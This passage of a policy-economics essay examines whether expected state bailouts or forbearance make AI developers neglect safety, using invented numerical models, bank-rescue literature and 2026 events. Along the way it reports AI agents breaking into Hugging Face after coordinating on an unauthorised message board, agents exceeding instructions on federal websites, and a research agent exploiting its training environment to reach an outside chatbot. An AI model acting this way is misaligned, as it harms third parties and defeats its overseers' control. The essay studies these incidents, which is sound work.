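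*OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, attributed this to the quality of OpenAI's new model and to the price and data-retention rules of Anthropic's. *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026) describes an August survey in which 53 of 162 companies named OpenAI as their main platform for running AI agents, the technology that had gone wrong. That was more than named any other developer.

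These figures are limited because Ramp's customers lean towards technology companies, and OpenAI might have grown faster without the incident. Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that 1 percent of the businesses Ramp tracks make 80 percent of those businesses' payments to OpenAI and Anthropic. Small customers' loyalty may therefore matter little, while a few large customers could put real pressure on a developer if they chose to.

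The investigation was cheap for OpenAI. Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, estimates that it used $4 million to $15 million of computing power, while OpenAI had committed to spend $1.4 trillion over eight years, or about $20 million an hour. The incident may have harmed OpenAI more in other ways, since an OpenAI engineer said the company was deliberately slowing its research to improve security. Forlini also expected the company's handling of the incident to affect the price of its planned share sale.

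There is less evidence about staff. A former employee told Forlini that his friends at OpenAI had become reluctant to talk about the incident, but Forlini reported no resignations. Anthropic lost US government business after a dispute over how the government could use its models, not after an accident.

Customers had little reason to leave OpenAI, because the break-in mainly harmed another company and the models they paid for still worked. A disaster that killed many people could provoke a much stronger reaction, but a company might still expect its reputation to recover. Montenegro and Ashley note that CrowdStrike, whose faulty update disabled millions of computers in 2024, regained its standing within a year by disclosing the problem quickly and changing its procedures.

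### Avoiding harm or avoiding discovery

A failure can damage a developer's reputation only if people hear about it. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, OpenAI did not know what its agents had done until Hugging Face wrote about the attack. Anthropic then checked its own records and found three unrelated cases in which its AI had done something similar. It might not have checked without the publicity about OpenAI.

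OpenAI was slow to give details of the attack, and others in the industry publicly pressed it for more (Forlini, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that a week after the first disclosure, Hugging Face published a 23-page account, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier statement. In August, two OpenAI employees gave a much fuller account at a security conference, and many people praised the company's candour. By then, outsiders already knew about the attack, so OpenAI had less to lose by being open.

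A company can also try to repair its reputation with a visible gesture. In September OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to the board of the non-profit foundation that controls it. *OpenAI Report Card* said the timing looked like public relations, and noted that an agreement with California required the foundation to add an independent director by late October anyway. Christiano may still make the company more careful, but his appointment alone is weak evidence that it has become so.

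The nuclear industry was also tempted to hide bad news. After Three Mile Island, the plant's owner sued the manufacturer, and damaging information about both companies began to come out. Trout reports that other nuclear companies pressed the two to settle, which kept more evidence from the public and protected the industry's reputation.

But secrecy also encouraged candor. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) at first sent its inspection reports to the whole industry, and its inspectors softened their wording because chief executives feared the consequences. Taylor and Wolak write that discussions became more candid once INPO sent each report only to the plant's owner. Customers and voters never saw the grades, so they could not punish a bad plant, but INPO did tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission about serious problems.

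A developer's decision to look for problems depends on whether it expects others to find them. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that its agents have secretly broken into another company (again, the figures are invented). If the developer searches its records, it will find and disclose any break-in, and the disclosure will cost it $200 million of business. If it doesn't search and outsiders discover the break-in, it will lose $400 million. Searching therefore costs it $40 million on average, ignoring the cost of the search itself.

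If regulators inspect developers' records, outsiders might have a 60 percent chance of finding out about a break-in. Not looking for break-ins would cost the developer $48 million on average, so it looks. If the developer expects regulators not to inspect, the chance might fall to 25 percent and the average cost to $20 million, so it doesn't look. A developer that expects leniency therefore has less reason to look for the smaller failures that might warn of a catastrophe, even though nobody could hide the catastrophe itself.

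## How much limited liability and competition already explain

A developer has reasons to neglect safety even if it expects no help from the state. It cannot lose more than it owns, it has rivals to beat, and its founders may think a disaster nearly impossible. Expected protection matters only if it leads the developer to neglect safety more than it already would for these reasons.

### A company that could not pay for the harm

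*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who treats liability of $100,000 the same as liability of $30,000. Similarly, a developer worth $500 billion that could cause $5 trillion of harm can lose at most a tenth of that amount, so it weighs at most a tenth of the harm when it decides how long to test a model.

In the earlier model of care (all the figures are invented), such a developer spends $3.2 billion on care instead of the $5.5 billion that would be best for society, and accepts a 0.2 percent chance of disaster instead of 0.02 percent. A bailout that halves its potential loss weakens an incentive that was already too small, and doubles the chance of disaster it accepts to 0.4 percent.

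The bailout accounts for less than a quarter of the shortfall in care but slightly more than half of the increase in society's expected loss. Limited assets raise that loss from $1 billion to $10 billion, and the bailout raises it to $20 billion. The bailout's share of the increase is larger because a company that already takes too little care has only its most useful precautions left to cut.

Limited assets can also lead a company into a dangerous activity it should avoid altogether. Shavell imagines an electric utility with $100 million of assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of losses. The developer might likewise train a model that costs society more than it is worth. Even with ideal care, the model would cost society $6.5 billion in safety spending and expected harm, but the developer faces a cost of only $4.2 billion, so it would train a model worth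 $5 billion. The expected bailout lowers the developer's cost to $3.5 billion, so it would then also train a model worth $4 billion.

Trout reports that studies of environmental liability find strong evidence of the judgment-proof effect. But he notes that care is slightly cheaper for a company that might go bankrupt, because if it does, the money it spent on care would otherwise have gone to its victims. The discount is roughly equal to the chance of disaster, so it hardly matters for a tail risk.

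### When protection adds little and when it adds a lot

The table shows what happens to three developers if they expect the state to cover half their loss.

| Developer's worth | Harm it could cause | Best chance of disaster for society | Chance it accepts without protection | Chance it accepts with protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20bn | $5tn | 0.02% | 5% | 5% |
| $500bn | $5tn | 0.02% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
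| $500bn | $100bn | 1% | 1% | 2% |

The $20 billion start-up has so little to lose that it takes no care, and a bailout cannot reduce its care further. In the last row, the developer could pay for all the harm, so it takes the right amount of care unless it expects protection, and the whole shortfall is due to that protection. The protection would be something like a cap on liability, or compensation that the state pays to victims and never recovers from the company, rather than a rescue from bankruptcy, because a developer worth $500 billion would survive a $100 billion bill.

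Some developers have moved towards the last row of the table. Trout (2025) thought a sudden liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover, would probably bankrupt many AI start-ups, though perhaps not Anthropic, which might be able to raise more money. By October 2026 Anthropic held more than six times that amount. As developers grow richer, limited assets explain less of any carelessness about disasters of this size, and expected state protection could explain more.

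The table assumes strict liability. Under a negligence rule, a company owes nothing if it took the care the law requires. Shavell shows that this stronger incentive can lead a company to take full care even if it could not pay for all the harm.

In the example, the $500 billion developer would still find it cheaper to be negligent, but a developer worth more than about $1.8 trillion would meet the standard. Expecting state protection could make even a developer that large negligent. A developer worth $2 trillion would spend the required $5.5 billion on care if it expected no help, but only $3.9 billion if it expected the state to cover half its loss. The chance of disaster would then rise from 0.02 to 0.1 percent.

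### The fear of running out of money

The judgment-proof model includes only a company's present assets. Evans and Gilpatric's model adds the owners' wish to keep their future profits, known as the **survival motive**. Trout notes that when a lack of profit is the main threat to a company, its owners take even less care than the judgment-proof model predicts.

Suppose every extra $1 billion of safety spending raises the $500 billion developer's chance of running out of money by 0.2 percentage points. That costs its owners another $1 billion on average, so each dollar spent on safety in effect costs them two dollars. The developer now accepts a 0.4 percent chance of disaster instead of 0.2 percent.

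An expected bailout could make this developer more careful or less, depending on when the help would come:

| What the developer expects | Chance of disaster it accepts |
|---|---|
| No bailout | 0.4% |
| Full rescue if it runs out of money, none after a disaster | 0.2% |
| Half its value restored after either kind of failure | 0.6% |
| Half its value restored after a disaster only | 0.8% |
| Full rescue if it runs out of money, half its value restored after a disaster | 0.4% |

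To help struggling developers without making them careless, a government would therefore have to convince them that it would treat the two kinds of failure differently. In the last row, developers expect the same treatment for both, and the good and bad effects cancel out.

Trout thinks many AI start-ups probably fear falling behind their competitors more than they fear liability for a rare disaster. A start-up that stalls may lose its investors, and then have to close or sell itself to owners who want faster growth. He also cautions that the theory assumes a company's profits cluster around one typical result. Wealth and care are less regularly related when a company has bet everything on a product that will either succeed or fail.

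### Rivals, copied research and confident founders

Competition rewards developers for fixing faults that customers notice, but Trout argues that the race for market share leads them to neglect catastrophic risks. He points to reports that companies rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after release.

Trout cites a survey in which 70 percent of machine-learning experts said safety research deserved more priority. When the question mentioned everyday problems such as biased decisions, about as many wanted more priority, but fewer said "much more". He takes this as a sign that catastrophic risks are especially neglected. The survey is weak evidence about the cause of this neglect, since experts might give the same answers if developers were neglecting these risks because they expected lenient regulators.

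State protection can also make developers less willing to fund safety research that rivals can copy or, as Friedman adds, reverse-engineer. Suppose a technique would cost $1.5 billion to develop and save each developer that used it $2 billion in expected losses. Any developer would gain by developing it alone, but each would rather wait for another to pay. If they all expected the state to cover half their losses, the technique would save each developer only $1 billion, and none would have a reason to develop it alone.

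State protection can increase the danger more when a developer's founders are overconfident, even though founders who think a disaster almost impossible will not give much thought to a rescue. In the earlier example, a developer that thought the danger was a tenth of its true size left a 2 percent chance of disaster. If it also expected the state to cover half its loss, it would leave a 4 percent chance. Protection would then add two percentage points, compared with 0.2 points at a developer that judged the danger correctly.

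### Too little safety without any state protection

In Tsoy's model of the AI supply chain, the company that supplies the language model can invest too little in safety even without state protection. Its customers might be competing travel agencies that run chatbots. The supplier first decides how much data to collect for safety training. Each agency then negotiates a fee, adds its own safety training and decides how much to sell. More safety training reduces accidents, with diminishing returns. Accidents bring the agencies fines or damage their reputations, but they affect the supplier only because agencies will pay less for a less safe model.

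The supplier's training makes every agency safer, but the supplier negotiates with each one separately and receives only part of what the training is worth to them. Suppose it receives half the value through flat fees, and 100 of its training examples are as useful as ten an agency collects for its own business. As long as the agencies still do some training themselves, the supplier collects only about a quarter of the data that would maximise the whole industry's profit. The agencies would gain by jointly paying it to collect more, but separate negotiations don't produce such a deal.

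Tsoy then adds regulation. A minimum standard for the agencies' products makes them safer if it exceeds what the agencies would have chosen. A standard for the supplier's model may only replace some of the agencies' own training, but it never makes the final product less safe. Either standard can backfire if it is so strict that agencies stop using the model or the supplier leaves the market. Higher fines also encourage safety but reduce profits, while subsidies can increase both at public expense. Moving existing liability from the agencies to the supplier changes nothing, because the supplier recovers the cost through higher fees.

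These results concern everyday accidents and assume perfect enforcement. Companies that expected forbearance would return to the level of safety they preferred. The model also includes no reward for being first, and adding rival suppliers lowers fees without changing investment in safety, so the model cannot show how a race between frontier developers would affect safety.

### How much is left for protection to explain

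If a race doubles the cost of taking care for the $500 billion developer, and the developer expects the state to cover half its loss, it accepts a 0.8 percent chance of disaster, as in the earlier model. This is forty times the best level for society. Limited assets multiply the chance by ten, the race doubles it, and protection doubles it again. A fortyfold increase equals slightly more than five doublings, and protection accounts for one of them, so by this measure it contributes about a fifth of the problem.

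Developers probably expected the state to cover less than half of their losses, since by December 2026 they had little reason to count on so much help after causing a disaster. If a developer expected the state to cover a tenth of its loss, the chance of disaster would rise by only about 11 percent. Nobody has measured these effects, but limited assets and competition probably explain much more of developers' neglect of the largest catastrophes than expected bailouts do. Expected protection could be the main cause of neglect for harms that a developer could pay for in full, if competition and overconfidence were weak.

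Expectations of state protection may be worth removing even if they account for only a small share of the risk. The causes multiply in this model, so a developer that stopped expecting the state to cover half its loss would halve the chance of disaster, however strong the competition was.

The other causes need different remedies. Requiring a developer to hold more assets would put more of its own money at risk, but Shavell (2004), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, warns that such requirements may wrongly exclude companies with few assets. Trout adds that the requirements could push more companies towards bankruptcy. Public grants can pay for research that rivals would copy. If developers are racing, safety rules need to bind all of them so that none falls behind by complying. Rules can also restrain founders who underestimate the danger.

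Safety rules are one of the main remedies for the neglect that limited assets and competition cause, but they work only if developers expect the state to enforce them. Forbearance weakens that expectation, so it may do more harm than a bailout even where limited assets and competition cause most of the neglect.

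## How moral hazard would show in developers' conduct

A developer that counted on state protection might test its models for less time, employ fewer safety staff or abandon its published promises, but so might one that was losing customers to a rival. To tell these causes apart, a researcher would need a reliable measure of care and an event that changed what some developers expected from the state without affecting the rest. The events of 2026 provided plenty of conduct to study, but little evidence of either kind.

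### What outsiders can measure

The gap between the end of training and release is an imperfect measure of testing time. Release dates are public, but developers seldom say when testing began, and they do some of it during training. A long gap can also mean that the tests went badly or that the government delayed the release. Even a known testing time is a poor guide to thoroughness when software does much of the work. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continually trying to break out of its research systems. A week of that may find more flaws than a month of manual testing. Test results would be more useful than test length, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that benchmarks for responsible AI are not keeping up with the technology, although almost all leading developers publish capability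 results.

Spending on safety staff and computing power is a more direct measure of care. OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing power that the monitored models used. Such figures are scarce, and each developer decides what to count as safety. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability teams in 2026, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), but reliability can also mean keeping a paid service running. More dangerous models require more safety spending, so protection may fall even as a developer's budget grows.

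Published safety policies are easier to track, because a researcher can date every change. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation group METR, lists a promise to halt development if a dangerous ability emerges before the safeguards are ready. But a developer that expected leniency could leave the promise in its policy and ignore it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company's leaders reject the advice of its internal safety group, so they could take more risk without changing the policy.

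A pause is imperfect evidence that a developer is careful. It is expensive and hard to fake, but developers usually pause because something has gone wrong, so a careless developer may have more reason to pause. Pauses are also rare. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that a slowdown in August might be the first public case of a leading developer holding back a model specifically because of what it could do in a cyberattack.

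A rise in disclosed incidents could mean more accidents or more honest reporting. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies themselves had reported fewer than 2 percent of the AI incidents they studied. General warnings to investors are no better as a measure of developers' care. The share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as a material risk rose from 12 percent in 2023 to 72 percent in 2025, and changes in care cannot explain all of that rise. Similarly, after US regulators issued cybersecurity guidance in 2011, companies began to warn of hacking regardless of their exposure, and the warnings became less useful for predicting which companies would suffer a breach.

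Moral hazard would lead developers to buy less insurance. A developer that expects the state to pay for a disaster has less reason to buy cover, like the European households that went without flood insurance. But cover may also be low because insurers refuse to sell more, or because a developer with more than $100 billion in cash prefers to pay for smaller accidents itself. Insurance contracts are also private, so outsiders rarely learn how much they cover.

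### Separating protection from other causes

Even a perfect measure of care would leave what economists call an identification problem, because a hasty release does not reveal its own cause.

The usual remedy is to compare how conduct changes among developers that lose protection and among those that keep it. In an invented example, three developers lose a protection they had expected and three others keep theirs. Average testing time rises from 60 to 75 days among those that lost it, and from 60 to 70 among those that kept it. Ten of the extra days are attributed to something that affected all six, perhaps a frightening accident. The other five are the estimated effect of losing protection, provided that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

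The study of German savings banks worked this way. Three recent events in AI might substitute for the ruling that ended those banks' guarantees.

| Event | Whose expectations it could have changed | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Officials rule out a bailout, November 2025 | Mostly OpenAI's | OpenAI's talk of a backstop had raised expectations only a day or two before |
| Export controls force Anthropic to withdraw two models, June 2026 | Anthropic's most, then OpenAI's | Such controls delay releases whatever developers expect |
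| Press reports of a government stake, July 2026 | Those of all the leading US developers | No leading US developer is left for comparison |

The November denials may not have changed expectations, because some people soon took a remark by the White House's AI czar as a hint of support. The July reports described only a proposal.

The June controls are the best candidate because they were an action, not just a statement, and they hit Anthropic harder than any other developer. But other developers saw the controls too, and if they concluded that Washington might also restrict them, a comparison with Anthropic would understate the effect. There was also very little time to observe the effect, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face a month later and gave every developer a new reason to be careful.

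A researcher could instead compare developers that officials favour with those they do not. But a developer can lose officials' favour because it is careful, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon. If cautious companies quarrel with officials more often, the disfavoured companies will look more careful even if no company's care depends on the protection it expects.

Comparing stand-alone companies with units of large ones avoids that difficulty. A change in the chance of a bailout should affect OpenAI much more than Google DeepMind, whose parent can fund it without state help. But events that make a bailout more likely, such as a market crash, also leave stand-alone companies short of cash. A researcher might separate the two effects by comparing different kinds of testing within each company. A cash shortage should reduce testing for both everyday and catastrophic faults, whereas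 the prospect of a bailout should mainly affect testing for catastrophic ones. If only testing for catastrophic faults fell as a bailout became more likely, expected protection would be a more plausible cause.

### How many releases a test would need

Suppose a researcher did find a clean event, which changed expected protection for three of six developers. Each developer releases three models a year, and testing time varies between releases with a standard deviation of 30 days. (These figures are invented too.) With one year of data before the event and one after, the researcher would compare four averages, each based on nine releases.

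Each average has a standard error of 30/√9 = 10 days. The comparison combines all four averages, so its standard error is √(4 × 10²) = 20 days. An effect must be about 2.8 times the standard error, or 56 days, for the researcher to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 percent significance level. If developers normally test for 60 days, they would have to stop testing almost completely before the researcher could expect to notice.

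The smallest detectable change is probably larger than this, because releases from the same developer are not independent. A new head of safety or a shortage of chips may affect everything a company releases that year. If a developer's three releases in a year always moved together, each average would effectively rest on three observations instead of nine. The standard error would rise to about 35 days and the smallest detectable change to 97 days, which is longer than the tests.

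Waiting for more data would not help much. Even assuming releases are independent, detecting a cut of two weeks would take 16 years of data on each side of the event, and detecting a cut of one week would take 64 years. A study that found no effect would therefore be weak evidence that there was none.

### OpenAI before and after the July break-in

With so little data, one can only judge how well each explanation fits the record. The largest episode was the break-in at Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

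Some of what OpenAI did before the attack fits moral hazard. 日本時事新聞 reports that an internal service that OpenAI's models were misusing broke down on July 4, and that the company began treating this as a security incident the next day. On July 8 OpenAI nevertheless launched experiments with tens of thousands of agents, some of which used the same service to organise the attack. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had focused its monitoring on the work it thought riskiest and had not covered every training run in which models used tools. A company might take such risks because it was sure of lenient treatment, but it might also do so because it was in a hurry or trusted its barriers too much. The outside investigators studied the agents' reasoning, not the managers'.

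OpenAI's response is harder to reconcile with confidence in state protection. On August 7 it announced that it could not rule out a "critical" level of hacking ability in its unreleased model Astra. Its April 2025 framework requires safeguards during the development of any model that reaches this level, even if the company never releases it. Axios' *Exclusive: OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI expanded its testing and slowed its work on Astra. That month OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and feedback) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold. The company said that its stricter security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

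OpenAI stopped again in September, after a research agent found a flaw in its training environment and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1, and 北京商报 reports that it decided not to restart the affected run. On September 28 it also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company's head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

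*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that President Trump had said a few days before the pause that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". If OpenAI took care only when it feared the White House, it had little reason to pause then.

OpenAI had others to fear, however, because it had just disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. Lawmakers were pressing developers to slow down, industry executives were due at the White House the following week, and California sued the company less than two months later. The pauses may have been partly meant to avoid punishment. In that case, they count against the idea that OpenAI felt protected, but they support the assumption behind moral hazard that a developer takes more care when it expects to bear the consequences of carelessness.

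OpenAI also made more lasting changes. By November it was training its frontier models without internet access, and a central system could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That time isn't strictly comparable with September's delay, much of which may have been people deciding what to do. A model and its safeguards must now pass a safety review before staff can use the model in their ordinary work, and another before its public release. These changes are better evidence of care than a two-week pause, but OpenAI made them after a scare, and moral hazard would mostly affect the care it took before one.

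Anthropic had less reason to expect favours from Washington, but it behaved in much the same way. After a review of more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs found escapes by its own models, it paused training it considered non-essential and moved engineers to safety work. The two developers' similar responses to similar accidents suggest that the accidents mattered more than each developer's standing in Washington.

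OpenAI's lobbying is mixed evidence of moral hazard. In a policy statement, the company asked for mandatory national safety rules and supported four California bills, including one on standards for AI auditors. A company that relied on weak regulation would be unlikely to ask for stricter rules unless it expected them to burden its rivals or never to pass. But OpenAI also backed the Illinois bill that would have shielded developers from liability for catastrophes.

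### Weakened pledges and two scorecards

Developers weakened their formal promises while adding safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that by June 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had diluted or dropped pledges to pause, some of which now depend on what competitors do.

Expected bailouts don't explain this pattern well, because the four companies include one that had fallen out with the government and two that are rich enough not to need a rescue. Competition is a better explanation, especially for the conditions about rivals. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will not slow down unless the whole industry does.

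Expected leniency could still have played a part, if all four thought that no regulator would insist on such pledges. But a developer that was sure of leniency could have kept its pledge and broken it. Deleting a promise makes more sense if someone might enforce it. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework to show how its practices matched new legal requirements in California and the EU. Such laws may have made developers warier of promising more than the law requires, so some of the retreat may have come from expecting enforcement.

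The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strong action on catastrophic AI risk, also grades the developers. It published the winter edition of its grades in December 2025, as Cumming (2025) describes in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, and the summer edition in July 2026.

| Developer | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
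| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ |
| xAI | D | F |

Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon took place between the two editions. Its grade stayed the same while OpenAI's fell, as one would expect if losing the government's favour had made Anthropic relatively more careful. This is very weak evidence, because the gap is one step on the grading scale and the institute had meanwhile added a reviewer and indicators for safety incidents and military work. Reviewers also choose their own weights within each category, and the institute can't check companies' official reports, so it has to assume they are truthful. Axios notes that several reviewers worry about advanced AI, which implies that their views may make every grade harsher, but that would not explain why OpenAI's grade fell and Anthropic's didn't.

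The summer edition also stopped collecting evidence on June 3, nine days before the export controls. It can therefore serve as a baseline for measuring changes after the controls, but those changes would include everyone's reaction to the break-in.

### Penalties, hiding and the records a test would need

Penalties complicate any measure that relies on developers' own disclosures. Suppose a developer discovers that its agents have broken into another company (again with invented figures). If it confesses, it pays a $100 million fine. If it keeps quiet, it has a one-in-four chance of being found out by outsiders and paying $500 million. Hiding costs $125 million on average, so it confesses. If the state then doubles the fine for self-reported incidents but leaves the other penalty unchanged, confessing costs $200 million, so the developer hides the break-in.

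A developer has a financial reason to report an incident only if the penalty for hiding it is greater than the ordinary fine divided by the chance of discovery. In the example, that penalty would have to rise above $800 million.

If the state doubled the fine, developers would disclose fewer incidents, and a researcher counting disclosures might wrongly conclude that developers had become more careful. If the state instead became more lenient about incidents that developers report, disclosures could rise simply because developers had less to lose by reporting, and the researcher could just as easily mistake the rise for moral hazard.

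Confidential reporting could reduce the problem, as it did among American nuclear operators. Allmendinger and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public. At OpenAI, any employee can propose an incident for publication, and if people disagree, the internal safety group decides. This process may reveal more failures, but the company still chooses which ones outsiders see.

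Independent investigators can learn more, within limits. Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI for six days without payment and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. The company could remove non-public information from their account, but they said it removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions beyond the cases they noted. Their remit did not cover earlier incidents in training. The Decoder reports that for future investigations METR wants access to the models involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff and a way to search the training data.

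Access of that kind would help to explain why agents misbehave, but a test for moral hazard needs records of why managers decided as they did. For each major model, developers would have to record when testing started and finished, which planned tests they cancelled and why, how much staff time and computing power they spent, and whether leaders overruled the safety group. To know whose expectations an event had changed, researchers would also need evidence such as board papers or confidential surveys in which executives estimated the chance of a fine, a suspension or a rescue.

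Some of this paperwork may soon exist. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If developers had to file those documents with a regulator, researchers could study many more decisions than the few public releases each year. With 48 independent decisions per developer each year instead of three, and the same variation in testing time, the comparison of six developers could detect a two-week change in testing time after one year instead of 16.

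## Keeping state support uncertain

If a government cannot convince developers that it would never rescue them, it could refuse to say what it would do. Central banks have often treated commercial banks this way, and call the policy **constructive ambiguity**. They hope that banks will stay careful because nobody has promised them help, while officials remain free to give it. AI developers have no established guarantee that silence could weaken, so the same policy might make them more confident of a rescue.

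### From announced rules to deliberate silence

A lender of last resort, usually a central bank, lends to troubled banks when nobody else will. In 1873 the journalist Walter Bagehot argued that such a lender should announce in advance how it would behave. But banks can exploit a rule they know. If a central bank promised to save every bank with more than $100 billion of assets, a bank with $90 billion would have a reason to grow.

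Wrightson's *E. Gerald Corrigan* records that Corrigan, the president of the New York Fed, defended "constructive ambiguity" before a US Senate committee in May 1990. He wanted to keep it uncertain what the authorities would do for a troubled institution, how they would do it and when. He said that the markets' dislike of uncertainty was "just the point".

Lacker (2010), in *Reflections on Economics, Policy and the Financial Crisis*, considers this a fair description of US policy from the rescue of Continental Illinois until 2008, although officials never adopted it by name. They encouraged banks and their lenders to act as if unprotected, but stood ready to step in.

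### The promise a government wants to break

In an invented example, a developer's collapse would cost the economy $100 billion and a rescue would cost $40 billion. The developer has a 5 percent chance of collapsing if it expects a rescue, but only a 1 percent chance if it expects none, because it takes more care. A government that always rescues loses $2 billion on average and one that never does loses $1 billion, so the government should promise never to rescue.

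Once the developer is collapsing, however, a rescue saves $60 billion. The government would do best if the developer believed the promise and the government then broke it, which would cost only $400 million on average, but a developer that can work this out will not believe the promise.

Economists call this problem **time inconsistency**, meaning that the best policy to announce is no longer the best one to carry out when the time comes. *Bailouts, Time Inconsistency, and Optimal Regulation* (Chari and Kehoe, 2013) models bankruptcy as costly but also as a reason for managers to do their jobs well. In the model, a government that could bind itself would therefore leave private contracts alone, but one that can't is tempted to interfere later.

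### Rescue by lottery

Freixas (1999), in *Optimal Bail-Out, Conditionality and Creative Ambiguity*, gives a formal defence of uncertainty. If a central bank cannot commit to a policy in advance, it weighs the costs and benefits of a rescue when a bank fails. Banks foresee this decision and arrange their borrowing to gain as much as they can from it. If the central bank can commit, its best policy for some banks is a "mixed strategy" of rescuing them with a fixed probability.

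Freixas generally finds that a bank should enter the rescue lottery only if it has little uninsured debt, because a rescue pays lenders who have no deposit insurance. The condition may reverse if those lenders monitor the bank closely, because it then makes sense to favour banks with many of them. A bank that qualifies still has only a chance of being rescued.

The earlier model of a developer's care suggests why a lottery might be worthwhile. In that model, the developer accepts a 0.2 percent chance of disaster if it expects no rescue, 0.29 percent if it expects an even chance of one, and 0.5 percent if it is certain of a full rescue. With even odds, the state would save the company half the time, but the danger would rise by less than a third as much as under a certain rescue.

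*A dynamic analysis of bank bailouts and constructive ambiguity* reaches a similar result for banks. When the rescuer commits to bailing out the bank only with some probability, the bank in the model holds more capital and cash than the minimum, unless these are too expensive.

Both results depend on the rescuer obeying the lottery. Goodfriend and Lacker (1999), in *Limited Commitment and Central Bank Lending*, imagine a central bank that spins a roulette wheel before each decision. Sometimes the wheel would land on letting a bank fail when the central bank badly wanted to lend, and the central bank would ignore the result. Tax authorities do manage to audit at random, because they have learned that people cheat more when audits stop. But a tax authority makes many small decisions and publishes the share of returns it audits, whereas rescues are rare and each one changes market expectations.

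Suppose a developer thinks the government is equally likely to be lenient, rescuing 90 percent of failing firms, or strict, rescuing 20 percent. The developer puts its own chance of rescue at 55 percent. It should raise that estimate to 77 percent if it sees the government rescue one similar firm, or lower it to 28 percent if it sees the government refuse. Goodfriend and Lacker fear a spiral in which each rescue encourages more risk-taking, which leads to more crises and more rescues.

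Past rescues gave banks reason to expect that they would be rescued too. Freixas cites a study of 104 failing banks around the world, of which the authorities rescued 73 and closed the rest. Lacker concludes that constructive ambiguity cannot work for long, because it relies on people being persistently wrong about what the government will do. He also blames it for some of the panic of September 2008, when US officials treated Lehman Brothers, the insurer AIG, the savings institution Washington Mutual and the bank Wachovia very differently within weeks, and investors kept changing their minds about which firms were safe.

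### Large firms and favoured firms

Official silence about whether the state would rescue a firm creates the least doubt when everyone can see that the firm's failure would be unbearable. In Freixas's model, the best policy is to rescue a bank whose failure would do society too much harm, so such a bank can expect a rescue even if officials don't promise one. Smaller banks remain in doubt, so ambiguity may also give large banks an advantage in borrowing.

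Ambiguity also leaves officials free to help their friends. Goodfriend and Lacker reply that a central bank has reason to avoid loans that look like cronyism, because the legislature may punish it. *Transparency and Ambiguity in Central Bank Safety Net Operations* (Enoch, 1997) recommends that officials explain their decisions afterwards, so that others can judge whether the help was proper. This is a good safeguard, but other firms also learn more from every explanation about how to qualify for help.

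Favouritism seems a greater danger with AI developers than with banks, because political favour already shaped how the US government treated Anthropic in 2026. Using a lottery to decide which developers to support would give them no reason to court officials, but officials with the power to choose would be unlikely to use one.

### The advantage of failing together

A government can more easily let one firm fail than several. *Too many to fail* (Acharya and Yorulmazer, 2007) models two banks that can invest in the same industry or in different ones. If only one fails, the other buys it and runs it well. If both fail, the only buyers are outsiders who would run the banks badly, so the regulator may prefer a bailout. This gives the banks a reason to invest in the same industry, because a failing bank is more likely to get help if the other fails too.

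In a simple version with two AI developers (again with invented figures), each company has a 10 percent chance of failing. If they make unrelated bets, both fail 1 percent of the time, and each has a 9 percent chance of surviving alone and buying its rival cheaply. If they make the same bet, both fail 10 percent of the time. The purchase is worth $20 billion to the survivor's owners, and a bailout when both fail is worth $50 billion to the owners of each company. Unrelated bets are then worth $2.3 billion on average to each company's owners and identical bets $5 billion, so the companies copy each other.

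Acharya and Yorulmazer propose that the state take a large enough stake in any bank it rescues. In the example, the developers would prefer unrelated bets if a bailout left their owners with less than the $20 billion they could gain from buying a rival. But owners left with too small a stake may run the company badly.

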